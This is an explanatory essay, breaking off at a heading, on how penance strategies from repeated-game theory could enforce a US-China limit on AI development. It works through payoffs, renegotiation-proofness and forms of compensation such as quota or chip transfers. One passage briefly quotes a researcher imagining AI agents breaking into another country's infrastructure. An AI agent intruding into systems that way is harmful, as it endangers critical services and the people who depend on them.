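# Penance strategies in AI agreements: punishing a breach by making the violator compensate the victim

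## Why the victim of a breach is tempted to forgive it

A penance strategy is a way to enforce an agreement between parties that have no court or police above them. A party that breaks the agreement takes a loss for a time, while the injured party does at least as well as it did before, and then both return to cooperating. Economists worked out the logic in the late 1980s for any two players who deal with each other repeatedly, such as competing firms. The strategy matters for AI because the most obvious punishment for breaking a limit on AI development is for the other side to drop the limit too, which also hurts the side imposing the punishment.

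Suppose that two rival states, in practice the United States and China, agree to limit their development of AI. One of them, the violator, breaches the agreement by doing development work that it forbids. The other, the victim, has kept to the limit. If the victim responds by developing without restraint, both states end up racing, which leaves them worse off than they were under the agreement. The victim therefore has a reason to forgive the breach, and a violator that foresees this has little reason to fear punishment.

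The United States and China have no binding limit of this kind, so nobody can observe how penance works between AI powers. The case for it rests on theory, published proposals and analogies with other agreements.

### What a limit might cover, and where the talks stand

The simplest proposal is a cap on compute, the computing power that a developer uses to train an AI system. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes such a cap, which the signatories would raise in steps as conditions allow. It would slow AI development without stopping it, since developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, is stricter. In it, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 once systems match top human experts, and restart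 in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs happen only in audited clusters.

Under a compute cap, a breach would be a training run above the permitted size. Under a pause, it could be any work on more capable systems, most likely in a data centre the state had not declared. In both cases the violator wants a head start that the other side notices too late.

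Actual diplomacy is far from either design. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts side by side. Neither passage sets any limits, and they match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

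Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump afterwards announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. It concerns the use of AI in war, not how far either country may develop it.

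The US and China are still competing over AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, and Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. As of early December 2026, Trump and Xi expected to meet once more before the end of the year, at the G20 summit in Miami. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He may well be right, but one reason such a treaty is unlikely is doubt about what would happen after a breach, and we can analyse that now.

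### The payoffs of a single round

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement to pause AI. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has each state choose between holding back and advancing, and assigns illustrative numbers to the four outcomes. The table shows what a state receives, depending on its own choice (rows) and its rival's (columns).

| | Rival holds back | Rival advances |
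|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| **State advances** | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

The numbers assume that each state values survival at 1 and strategic control over the outcome at a further 4. If both hold back, or both race, each expects half of the control. The probability of a catastrophe that wipes out all of this value is 10% if neither state advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each state, and mutual racing 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. A state that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the figures are only illustrative.

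This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of two parties who each do what is best for themselves and end up with a result that both dislike. If its rival holds back, a state gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by holding back; if its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by holding back. Without monitoring, each state therefore advances whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 1.0 when they could have had 2.5.

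Gan then adds monitoring. His game covers one "review block", the decisions both governments make at one public review date and the resulting outcome. The states first settle on a level of monitoring and pay for it, and each then chooses to pause or to advance in secret. If only one advances, the monitors may find out before its head start becomes decisive. The victim can then either restart its own program, which gives both states the racing payoff of 1.0, or keep waiting, which gives the violator 3.2 and the victim 0.6.

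Restarting the race is a credible threat in this game because R exceeds S. By restarting, the victim regains its half share of control, worth 1.2 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, and loses 0.8 through extra development costs and added risk to its survival. The threat can also work without near-certain detection. A breach is worth 3.2 to the violator if the monitors miss it and 1.0 if they catch it in time, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to lower its expected value to 2.5, the same as complying.

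The ranking of R above S can fail. Gan reruns the game with the much higher risks of the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% probability of catastrophe. The leading state would then rather sit still and let its rival advance than race, so its threat to race isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters a breach. The threat works only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause have made a race more survivable. So if both governments see a race as close to suicidal, they have the most to gain from an agreement but are least able to enforce it by threatening to race.

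The threat has a second gap, which matters more here. In Gan's game, a violator that has begun to advance cannot stop until the block ends, because Gan excludes any later choice to keep the game small. The victim therefore cannot consider the option a foreign ministry would probably propose first, in which the violator shuts the program down, both states return to the limit, and neither punishes the other. If the head start is still reversible, that option is worth 2.5 to each side. For the victim, restarting the race is worth 0.4 more than waiting but 1.5 less than returning to the agreement.

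### A threat that works if the violator believes it

Studying that third option requires a game that continues after the breach. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choices every round, and each can base its behaviour on what the other did earlier. They also care less about later rounds than about the present one. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much less. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next round counts as 0.9 today, and the same payoff one round later counts as 0.81.

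Gan's figures are totals for a single block that ends in a final outcome, possibly a catastrophe, with no later rounds. To simplify the arithmetic, the calculation here treats them as payoffs per round and sets δ at 0.9, which Gan does not do. This ignores the cost of monitoring and the possibility that a catastrophe or a decisive lead ends the game, and it assumes that the victim discovers every breach by the end of the round. Other numbers would move the thresholds, but the qualitative conclusion would hold as long as both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

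In the mildest version of the racing threat, both states race for one round after a breach and then return to the limit. The violator gains 0.7 from the breach, because it gets 3.2 instead of the 2.5 it would get by complying. In the next round it gets 1.0 instead of 2.5, a loss of 1.5, which discounting reduces to 1.35. The loss is nearly twice the gain, so a state will comply if it believes the threat.

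The totals lead to the same conclusion. A state that always complies, against a rival that does the same, collects 2.5 in every round, which is worth 25 in total when δ = 0.9. A state that breaches once and then accepts its punishment collects 3.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.81 × 25 = 24.35. The threat deters a breach unless δ falls below about 0.47, so even a fairly impatient government would comply.

The usual test of whether the violator should believe the threat is subgame perfection. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after any history of play, no player would gain by departing alone from what the strategies prescribe. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came. The one-round race passes this test because neither side gains by being the only one to hold back. Once the punishment round has begun and the victim expects its rival to race,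 the victim gets 1.0 by racing too and only 0.6 by holding back, and the violator faces the same comparison.

However, both states would prefer to stop together. At the start of the punishment round, going through with the punishment is worth 1.0 + 0.9 × 25 = 23.5 to each state, while skipping it and returning to the limit at once is worth 25. The victim therefore gains 1.5 from skipping the punishment, as does the violator. The victim lost 1.9 in the round when it held back alone (it got 0.6 instead of the 2.5 it expected), but a race will not recover that loss. The forgiveness temptation is the victim's incentive to skip a punishment that would hurt it as well as the violator.

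A harsher threat does not help. If the two states agreed in advance that a breach would end all cooperation and start a permanent race, a violator would lose 13.5 to gain 0.7, and no sane government would risk it. But once the race began, each state would gain 15 by calling it off. Racing is a punishment because it ends cooperation, and forgiving restores that cooperation, so a harsher punishment also gives both states more reason to forgive.

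A violator that expects forgiveness will commit the breach, because one breach followed by an immediate return to the limit is worth 3.2 + 0.9 × 25 = 25.7, while complying is worth 25. If the victim forgives every time, the violator can breach in every round, which leaves the victim with 0.6 per round, less than the 1.0 it would get in a race. The victim then does better to abandon the agreement, and both states are back where they would have been without one.

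### What changes when the two sides can talk

Farrell and Maskin (1989) made this problem precise in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. They object that subgame perfection requires only that no player would back out of a punishment alone, even though players who can communicate may also agree to back out together. After a breach, either player can suggest that they overlook it this once and carry on.

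Farrell and Maskin also see a kind of inconsistency in the threat of mutual racing. The two states hold back today because they believe that cooperation is sustainable. A single breach changes none of the payoffs behind that belief, so they should still hold it tomorrow, and then they have no reason to race. They may have promised to race when they signed the agreement, but nothing binds them to that promise either. Economists commonly assume that players who negotiate at the outset will pick a good equilibrium over a bad one. Farrell and Maskin argue that the same players will do this again after a breach, so the ability that helps them choose the good equilibrium also removes the threats it depends on.

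The United States and China would have the opportunity to forgive a breach. In September they agreed on an incident channel so that officials can talk quickly when something has gone wrong. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, sees it as useful in cases such as AI agents breaking into the other country's infrastructure, when each government would need to know whether a deliberate attack was under way. Avoiding mistaken retaliation is a good reason to have the channel, but it would also make it easier for the two governments to agree not to retaliate at all.

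Farrell and Maskin turned their objection into a test. A *continuation* of an equilibrium is what its strategies prescribe from some round onwards, given what has happened up to then. They call a subgame-perfect equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if none of its continuations is worse for both players than another. The one-round race fails this test because its continuation after a breach is worth 23.5 to each state, while its continuation after compliance is worth 25 to each. Two states in the first would therefore jointly switch to the second. Lengthening the race widens the gap.

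An equilibrium can pass the test and still be unattractive. If two states race in every round, whatever the other does, their equilibrium passes because it has only one continuation, and so contains nothing better to switch to. The test is also weak because it only compares an equilibrium's continuations with one another. The two states might still abandon the equilibrium for a different one that both prefer. Farrell and Maskin define a stronger version that covers this case, but in some games no equilibrium satisfies it.

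### Why a state might punish anyway

Farrell and Maskin call it a delicate question how far the past can bind anyone, and their own answer lies between two others. One is that the past should not affect behaviour at all, in which case no threat would work and repetition could never sustain cooperation. The other is subgame perfection, under which history can lead two players into a future that both dislike. Farrell and Maskin hold that history can select among futures that the players rank differently, but cannot get them to do something that hurts both when a better course is open. They argue that this position is plausible, but it cannot be proved, and a reader who thinks that governments stick to announced policies even when doing so hurts them will set the limit elsewhere.

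One reason for doing so is that a real breach tells the victim something about the violator. In Farrell and Maskin's model, each side knows everything about the other's payoffs, so the victim learns nothing from a breach, and a promise to comply from now on is as credible as it was at the start. An actual victim would wonder whether its rival ever meant to comply and what the rival will conclude from being let off. Suppose that forgiving one breach makes another certain two rounds after the first. The victim loses 1.9 from the second breach, or 1.71 when discounted to the round in which it must decide, which is more than the 1.5 it gains by forgiving. Punishment is then in its own interest. If forgiveness creates only a 50% chance of a second breach, the expected loss falls to about 0.86 and forgiving is again better for the victim. The victim's choice therefore depends largely on what it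 thinks the violator will learn from leniency, and the violator will try to present the breach as its last.

A violator's reputation with other countries could also matter. Finke assumes, pessimistically, that neither side can switch off the other's AI development, and concludes that the main reason to comply would be the damage a violation would do to a country's reputation. This damage has the advantage of falling on the violator without obliging the victim to race, but no one knows how large it would be. Finke notes that reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trading with each other, which he regards as uncertain. A country that expects its breach to deliver a decisive lead may not care much what its trading partners think.

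An angry government or public may also want to retaliate however much it hurts them. If the government values retaliation for its own sake at more than 1.5, it is no longer tempted to forgive. The payoff table omits this motive, and game theory cannot determine how strong it would be in a cabinet that believes a race might kill everyone. Anger seems an unreliable basis for a treaty anyway, because it varies with who is in office and apologies can soften it.

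Deterrence depends on how likely the violator thinks punishment is. If the threat is a one-round race, the violator expects to gain from a breach whenever it puts that chance below about 52%, because the expected loss is then less than 0.7. Threatening two rounds would lower the threshold to 27%, but it would also raise the victim's gain from forgiving from 1.5 to 2.85, and the violator knows this. Reputation and resentment may keep the violator's estimate above the threshold with some governments at some times. Farrell and Maskin looked for a remedy in the punishment itself. If only the violator loses from it, as in penance, the victim has no reason to skip it.

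## How a penance strategy works

In the simplest form of penance, one-sided advance, the violator returns to the limit while the victim may exceed it for a set time. Afterwards both stay within it. In each round of penance, the violator gets S = 0.6, because it alone stays within the limit, and the victim gets T = 3.2. If the victim let the breach go unpunished, it would get only 2.5.

### The rule, step by step

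A complete strategy has to cover every situation the two states can reach, including a violator that refuses its penance and a victim that abuses its freedom:

1. Both states hold back, and go on doing so while neither breaches the limit.
2. After a breach, the violator holds back and the victim advances, for k rounds.
3. If the violator advances during its penance, the count restarts and it owes k rounds again.
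4. If the victim departs from the rule, for example by advancing for longer than k rounds, it becomes the violator and owes k rounds itself. Whatever the original violator still owed lapses.
5. When the k rounds are over, both states hold back again.

Farrell and Maskin give essentially this rule for two-player games in general. They add that if both players cheat in the same round, player 2 does penance. That choice is arbitrary and does not affect the equilibrium, which only has to deter one player from cheating alone. Two governments could just as well agree that simultaneous breaches cancel out.

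With k = 1, the two states swap payoffs for one round after the breach. The violator gets 3.2 from the breach and then 0.6 from the penance, while the victim gets 0.6 and then 3.2. After that, both get 2.5 again.

The threat in step 4 matters only at the end of the penance, when the victim has to stop advancing. Until then, the victim needs no threat, because advancing while its rival holds back is its best possible result in any round. Stopping lowers its payoff by 0.7 a round, the same amount that tempted the violator to breach, so the prospect of a penance of its own has to deter it from continuing.

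The table shows each state's total payoff from different responses to a discovered breach, counting from the round after the breach. As before, it uses Gan's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9.

| What follows the breach | Violator | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate return to the limit | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| One round of mutual racing | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| One round of penance | 23.1 | 25.7 |
| Four rounds of penance | 18.5 | 27.4 |
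| Fourteen rounds of penance | 10.3 | 30.4 |
| Permanent mutual racing | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Both states would still rather skip a round of racing. The violator would also rather skip a round of penance, but the victim would lose 0.7 by agreeing, so it is no longer tempted to forgive. Unlike a longer race, a longer penance makes forgiveness less attractive to the victim, because each extra round gives it another 0.7 before discounting.

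Penance also punishes the violator more harshly than racing does. The violator's payoff is 0.6 in a round of penance and 1.0 in a round of racing. One round of penance deters a breach if the violator thinks the chance of punishment is at least 41%, compared with 52% for one round of racing. Four rounds of penance lower the threshold to 12%.

A short penance deters a breach without fully compensating the victim. One round of penance returns 0.7 of the 1.9 that the victim lost through the breach. With δ = 0.9, the victim needs four rounds to recover its loss. A treaty meant only to prevent breaches can therefore set a shorter penance than one also meant to compensate the victim fully.

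### Farrell's conjecture and its refutation

Joseph Farrell, the economist who first posed the problem, missed the idea of penance. In notes he circulated in 1983 and 1984, he defined renegotiation-proof equilibrium and conjectured that the only such equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect in every round. This is easy to believe if mutual defection is the only punishment considered.

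Van Damme (1986) refuted Farrell's conjecture in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. He proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure by itself, using punishments that always benefit the punishing player. A reviewer of the 1989 journal version called the conjecture "spectacularly wrong". In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, a short reply to van Damme, Farrell and Maskin (1989) acknowledged the correction and reported that they had independently found a theorem that also covers other two-player games.

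That theorem, which they prove in their longer paper of the same year, starts from the average payoffs per round that the players have agreed on, v₁ and v₂. Here both are 2.5. For each player i, one looks for a pair of actions aⁱ, one action for each player, to use when i is due for punishment. Write gⱼ(aⁱ) for what the other player j gets when both follow this pair. Write cᵢ(aⁱ) for the most that i could get in the round by doing whatever suits it best while j keeps to its part. The agreed payoffs are weakly renegotiation-proof for patient enough players if, for each player,

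cᵢ(aⁱ) < vᵢ and gⱼ(aⁱ) ≥ vⱼ.

The left-hand condition ensures that the punishment hurts the violator. It uses the violator's best payoff under punishment rather than the payoff it is supposed to get, because nobody can force the violator to cooperate in its own punishment. In the AI game, the violator is supposed to hold back and get 0.6, but it could advance and get 1.0. Even 1.0 is well below the agreed 2.5, so the victim can hurt the violator whether or not it cooperates.

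The right-hand condition removes the victim's reason to forgive. It requires that the victim get at least its agreed payoff while the punishment lasts, and here the victim gets 3.2 instead of 2.5. Every later point in the penance then lies between the penance payoffs (0.6 for the violator, 3.2 for the victim) and the agreed payoffs (2.5 each). Moving from one such point to another always helps one state at the other's expense, so they never both gain by skipping ahead.

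Farrell and Maskin also prove a near-converse. If no pair of actions satisfies the two conditions, even with the first inequality relaxed to "at most", no weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium delivers the agreed payoffs at any discount factor. So if two states can always talk after a breach, and if weak renegotiation-proofness correctly describes the effect of talking, an agreement that requires them to forgo a tempting advance needs something like penance to sustain it.

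Farrell and Maskin's published proof contained a mistake. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, which calls this kind of strategy a "penance punishment", gave a counterexample to one step. That step concerns agreements whose payoffs no single pair of actions produces, so the players must alternate between outcomes or randomise. Farrell and Maskin assumed that players who randomise independently can reach certain combinations of payoffs that in fact require them to coordinate their random choices. Günther thought the theorem could stand as written with a new proof, but the published correction by Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, needs slightly more demanding conditions. Neither the mistake nor the correction affects mutual restraint, because two states reach it through a single pair of actions, with both holding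 back every round.

### How patient the states must be, and how long penance can last

The theorem promises a result for "patient enough" players, and with Gan's payoffs we can work out how patient that is. Take a penance of one round. By breaching, the violator gets T instead of C now, and S instead of C in the next round. A breach does not pay if

T − C ≤ δ(C − S).

With the numbers in the table of payoffs this is 0.7 ≤ 1.9δ, so δ must be at least 0.37.

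The violator must also prefer serving its penance to refusing it. If it refuses, it advances against a victim that is advancing too, and gets R where it would have got S. Under step 3 it then still owes a round, so in the next round it gets S where it would have got C. Refusing does not pay if

R − S ≤ δ(C − S).

This is 0.4 ≤ 1.9δ, so δ must be at least 0.21. Any state patient enough to be deterred by a one-round penance is therefore also patient enough to carry it out after a breach.

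Longer penances reverse the order. With two rounds, deterrence requires a discount factor of only 0.29, but acceptance now requires 0.46, because the reward for serving the penance has moved further away. In general, refusing in the opening round of a k-round penance brings R − S at once and delays the return to normal by a round, which costs C − S at a distance of k rounds. The violator therefore accepts only if

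δᵏ ≥ (R − S)/(C − S).

The right-hand side is about 0.21. At δ = 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.229 after 14 rounds and 0.206 after 15, so 14 rounds is the longest penance the violator would accept. At δ = 0.8 the limit is six rounds, and at δ = 0.5 it is two. It is enough to check the opening round because refusing is most tempting then, as Ray (2006) points out in the lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. A violator that refuses later loses credit for the rounds it has already served.

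The table of totals also shows the limit. A 14-round penance followed by a return to the agreement is worth 10.3 to the violator, more than the 10.0 it would get from racing forever, but a 15-round penance would be worth only 9.9. A violator will accept almost any penance that takes less than the whole value of the agreement, and no penance can take more than that.

Farrell and Maskin say in their reply that, in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survives at exactly the same discount factors whether the players can renegotiate or can commit to racing forever after a breach. With Gan's payoffs, the threat of a permanent race works down to δ = 0.32, but a penance lasting a whole number of rounds works only down to 0.37. Penance also works down to 0.32 if a public random draw after each round decides whether the violator owes another, because its expected length can then fall between one round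 and two. This matters more for the theory than for any treaty, because a government that values the next round at a third of the present one would be a poor partner for any long-term agreement.

How heavily a government discounts the next round depends on how long a round lasts, roughly the time it takes to discover a breach and respond. A discount factor of 0.9 per year becomes 0.59 over five years and 0.35 over ten. At that rate, a breach would have to stay hidden for about ten years before a one-round penance of the same length stopped deterring it. Impatience is probably a smaller worry than the possibility that a program hidden for that long would have permanently decided the contest.

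The 14-round ceiling also assumes that the two states face the same game after the penance as before it. A one-sided advance makes this doubtful, because the victim keeps what it has built. Gan's model includes a leading state and a follower that starts six months behind. If the leader stands still and the follower advances from the start of a pause, the follower catches up in 12 months. Two years into the pause, it needs only 5.7 months, because the stock of computing power has kept growing. So if the leader is the violator, it could lose its entire lead in a year of penance, or in six months if the penance comes later in the pause. If the follower is the violator, a year of penance would widen the existing gap. Judging by these figures, which are also illustrative, an actual one-sided advance would have to be short, and perhaps shorter for one side than for the other.

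### When the victim does not want to advance

Advancing alone rewards the victim only if the victim prefers it to both sides holding back, so T must exceed C. With the values Gan gives to survival and control, T equals 5(1 − p₁) − 0.8, where p₁ is the probability of catastrophe when one state advances. Gan sets p₁ at 20%, which makes T 3.2. If p₁ exceeds 34%, T falls below C, which is 2.5, and the victim no longer wants permission to develop without restraint.

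If both governments see the risk this way, the agreement hardly needs enforcing. Neither gains from a breach, and each will hold back as long as it expects the other to. Enforcement is harder when they disagree about the risk. Suppose one government puts the danger of a lone advance at 20% and the other at 40%. The less worried government gains 0.7 from a breach. The more worried one would get 2.2 from advancing alone, 0.3 less than under mutual restraint, so it would rather forgive a breach than advance alone. The right-hand condition of the theorem therefore fails, and one-sided advance protects only the government that is less afraid of AI. The other would need different compensation, such as a transfer of chips or money.

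This seems a serious limitation. Governments disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and whichever of the two takes the danger more seriously presumably wants a limit more.

One-sided advance works better if the danger lies mainly in racing. If the risk from a lone advance stays at 20% but the risk from a race rises above about 53%, R falls below S, and the threat to restart a race stops being credible. Penance is still available because T and C have not changed, so the victim still gains from it. The violator no longer gains from refusing, even in the short run, because refusal would turn a one-sided advance into a race, which it fears more. However, the same fear of a race can work against the victim if the violator simply refuses to stop.

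### Why penance cannot support every bargain

Mutual restraint divides the benefits equally, but real agreements often favour one side. Farrell and Maskin show that in the prisoner's dilemma, any division passes their test as long as each player gets more than it would from mutual defection. The same punishment works for every division because it can leave the violator with only what it would get without an agreement, while giving the victim more than any agreement would.

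This depends on each player having only two actions. Farrell and Maskin also study two firms that sell the same product and want to keep its price high. In the Cournot version, each firm chooses how much to produce, production is free, and the price is 2 minus total output. The firms can earn at most 1 in total, by producing a total of 1. Patient firms could sustain any split of this profit if renegotiation were impossible, but with renegotiation each must get more than a ninth.

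The minimum share of one ninth comes from the cost of punishing a firm that has little to lose. Suppose firm 1's agreed share is exactly one ninth. To punish it, firm 2 has to produce so much that even firm 1's best reply earns no more than one ninth, and an output of 4/3 does this. If firm 1 stays out of the market during its punishment, as it should, the price is 2/3 and firm 2 earns 8/9, exactly its agreed share. If firm 1's share were smaller, firm 2 would have to produce more to punish it. The price would then fall further and firm 2 would earn less than under the agreement, so it would rather forgive the breach.

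The requirement is stricter in the Bertrand version, where the firms set prices and the cheaper one takes the whole market. Whatever price the punishing firm charges, the other can charge slightly less and earn almost as much. Farrell and Maskin address this by having the punishing firm pick its price at random, but each firm still needs about 32% of the profit for full collusion to meet the requirement.

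Some games allow no penance. Farrell and Maskin's example is stone-paper-scissors played for a prize of 1, where a tie gives both players nothing. The players could take turns winning and average a half each. To enforce this, one player would have to keep the other's payoff low while earning a high payoff itself. But whatever one player does, the other has a reply that earns at least as much as its opponent gets, so only random play, which averages a third each, can be sustained.

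Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, find a similar limit on one-sided bargains when an expert repeatedly advises a decision-maker who wants different things. The decision-maker could threaten to ignore the expert forever after one lie. If the two could not renegotiate, this threat would let the decision-maker get the truth every time and use it entirely for its own benefit. But ignoring the expert also hurts the decision-maker, who would soon want to start listening again. Under weak renegotiation-proofness, the decision-maker cannot get close to its best outcome and has to give the expert part of what the expert wants.

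A compute treaty is probably closer to the Cournot market than to the two-action dilemma, since a state decides how much computing power to use as well as whether to break the limit. The one-ninth threshold comes from a particular demand curve and does not apply directly to AI, but the reasoning behind it should still apply. If a treaty let one state use almost all the compute it could want and left its rival with very little, a breach by the rival would be hard to punish, because the favoured state would gain almost nothing from being released from its limit and the rival would have little left to lose. An agreement that relies on penance therefore has to give both sides a reasonable share, even if one has the bargaining power to demand more.

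### Whether the test is strong enough

Everything so far relies on weak renegotiation-proofness. Kivinen and Kuzmics report little disagreement that an equilibrium must meet this condition to survive renegotiation. But critics doubt that meeting it is enough, since even permanent racing does.

Farrell and Maskin's stronger version closes this gap. A weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is *strongly renegotiation-proof* if none of its continuations is worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Permanent racing fails this test because it gives each state 10, while mutual restraint with penance gives each state 25.

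Penance is strongly renegotiation-proof in the prisoner's dilemma. Farrell and Maskin show that for patient players, the strongly renegotiation-proof payoffs are exactly the efficient ones, meaning that no other way of playing the game could make both sides better off. With Gan's numbers, a state receiving penance gets 3.2, the highest payoff in the game, so any change that helps the violator must leave the victim worse off, whether the new plan comes from inside the agreement or outside it.

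The strong version is more restrictive in other games. In the Cournot market it raises the minimum share from a ninth to a quarter, because the punishing firm may no longer flood the market and waste profit that the two firms could have shared. In the Bertrand market, patient firms have no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Farrell and Maskin also admit that the definition may be too strict, because it rejects an equilibrium whenever both players would prefer some weakly renegotiation-proof alternative, even if the players would abandon that alternative in later talks. Economists have proposed several intermediate definitions, but Kivinen and Kuzmics note that there is no agreement on which is right.

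The weak version may also exclude punishments that would survive renegotiation, possibly including the threat to race. Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, model the renegotiation itself. After each round one player may propose a new plan, and the other accepts or rejects it. If the players expect that whoever rejects an offer to forgive will be rewarded at the proposer's expense, nobody makes such offers. A punishment that hurts both sides can then survive even though both would rather drop it. This argument is hard to apply to a treaty, because diplomats would have to treat a suggestion of leniency as an offence, and both governments would have to believe that diplomats would keep doing so in a crisis.

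The choice between these definitions makes little difference to mutual restraint. In Safronov and Strulovici's model, if the players are patient and have frequent chances to renegotiate, the outcomes that survive renegotiation in a game with Gan's payoffs are those that give each state more than 1.0, the value of racing. Mutual restraint gives each state 2.5, so it survives. The definitions differ on which punishments can support restraint, and penance is acceptable under the strictest of them.

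That last result assumes that the two states can only hold back or advance. If they can also pay each other, one-sided advance looks wasteful, since a round of it yields 3.8 in total and mutual restraint yields 5.0. Both could gain if they returned to the limit early and the violator paid the victim for agreeing to it. Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, prove that strongly renegotiation-proof equilibria exist in such games when the players are patient and have enough to pay with. Fines alone do not achieve this, because a player that owes a fine can refuse to pay it and cheat again. Their equilibria combine the fine with a period of play that is bad for the violator, so even a treaty that expects payment needs another penalty in reserve.

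## What the violator can pay with, and how much

Letting the victim advance alone is wasteful because the agreement was meant to prevent such advances. It lowers the joint payoff from 5.0 to 3.8 a round. Half of the drop comes from the risk of catastrophe, which rises from 10% to 20% when one state advances, and the other half comes from the victim's extra spending on development.

Suppose instead that the violator hands over something worth p and both states stay within the limit. The violator then gets 2.5 − p and the victim 2.5 + p. The victim prefers this to the 3.2 from advancing alone if p is more than 0.7, and the violator prefers it to the 0.6 from holding back alone if p is less than 1.9. The range of payments that both prefer widens with the length of the penance being replaced. Over four rounds of one-sided advance, the victim gains 2.4 and the violator loses 6.5, so any single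 payment between those amounts could replace all four rounds.

Bargaining determines how the two states split the 1.2 they save. A patient victim can hold out for nearly 1.9, while one in a hurry may accept little more than 0.7. Two governments in a crisis might well fail to agree on a figure, so a treaty should probably fix the payment, or a formula for it, before any breach occurs.

### Forms of payment

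The violator could compensate the victim with chips, part of its compute quota (the amount of computing power the agreement lets it use) or money. It could also shut down or destroy some of its own chips, or let inspectors see more than the agreement normally requires. The table compares these options with a one-sided advance.

| Form of penance | Cost to the violator | Gain to the victim | Effect on total AI risk | How to check it | Reversible? |
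|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided advance | Falls behind while holding back | Freedom to develop | Rises | Monitors confirm that the violator has stopped | No, the victim keeps what it builds |
| Transfer of chips | Loses hardware | More hardware, if it can use it | Little change if both keep to the limit | Serial numbers, with inspectors at both ends | Partly, since chips lose value quickly |
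| Transfer of compute quota | Runs fewer chips | May run more chips | Little change | The usual monitoring of data centres | Yes, on a set date |
| Money | Loses funds | Funds for any purpose | None directly | Payment records | Yes |
| Idling or destroying chips | Loses computing power | A better relative position | Falls | Inspectors watch the shutdown or destruction | Idling yes, destruction no |
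| Deeper inspection | Exposes secrets and pays for inspectors | Earlier warning of another breach | Falls if it prevents another breach | Inspectors report any refusal | Access can end, but the victim keeps what it learned |

Quota looks the most practical of these. No hardware has to cross a border, the monitors who already measure chip use can check the transfer, and the quota can revert to the violator on a date set in advance. Extra quota is valuable to the victim only if the limit constrains it, which requires that the victim own chips it isn't allowed to run or be able to obtain more.

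Compensating the victim with chips would be awkward whichever country broke the agreement. If the US did, it would have to send China the kind of chips its export controls now block. If China did, the US might have little use for Chinese chips. Either government might also worry that the other had tampered with the chips it sent.

Paying in money avoids these problems, but the right amount is hard to set. A treaty could fine the violator the market value of the computing power it misused. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 25,000 of them would cost about $780 million. A government that hoped to gain a strategic lead from a breach would treat such a fine as a minor expense. The payment has to reflect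 the breach's value to the violator or the harm to the victim, and neither has a market price.

When the violator idles chips, the victim gains only a weaker rival. If the victim cares only about its own computing power, its payoff stays at 2.5, which just satisfies Farrell and Maskin's condition that the punishing side do no worse than under the agreement. The victim then has no reason to waive the punishment but no strong reason to insist on it, so the violator could persuade the victim to drop it by offering a small concession elsewhere. Idling is more attractive to a victim that fears AI itself, because it is the only form of compensation that directly reduces the computing power in use.

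Deeper inspection works mainly by making the next breach harder. In Gan's example, the least monitoring that deters a breach gives a 32% chance of discovering one in time. Doubling the discovery rate raises that chance to 54% and lowers the expected value of a second breach from 2.5 to 2.0, but it would also cost each state another 0.86. If the violator paid both shares, it would lose 1.7, a little less than in a round of one-sided advance. That loss includes only the resources used for monitoring. Losing military or commercial secrets could matter more, and is one reason even an innocent suspect might resist inspection.

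### What happens if the violator refuses to pay

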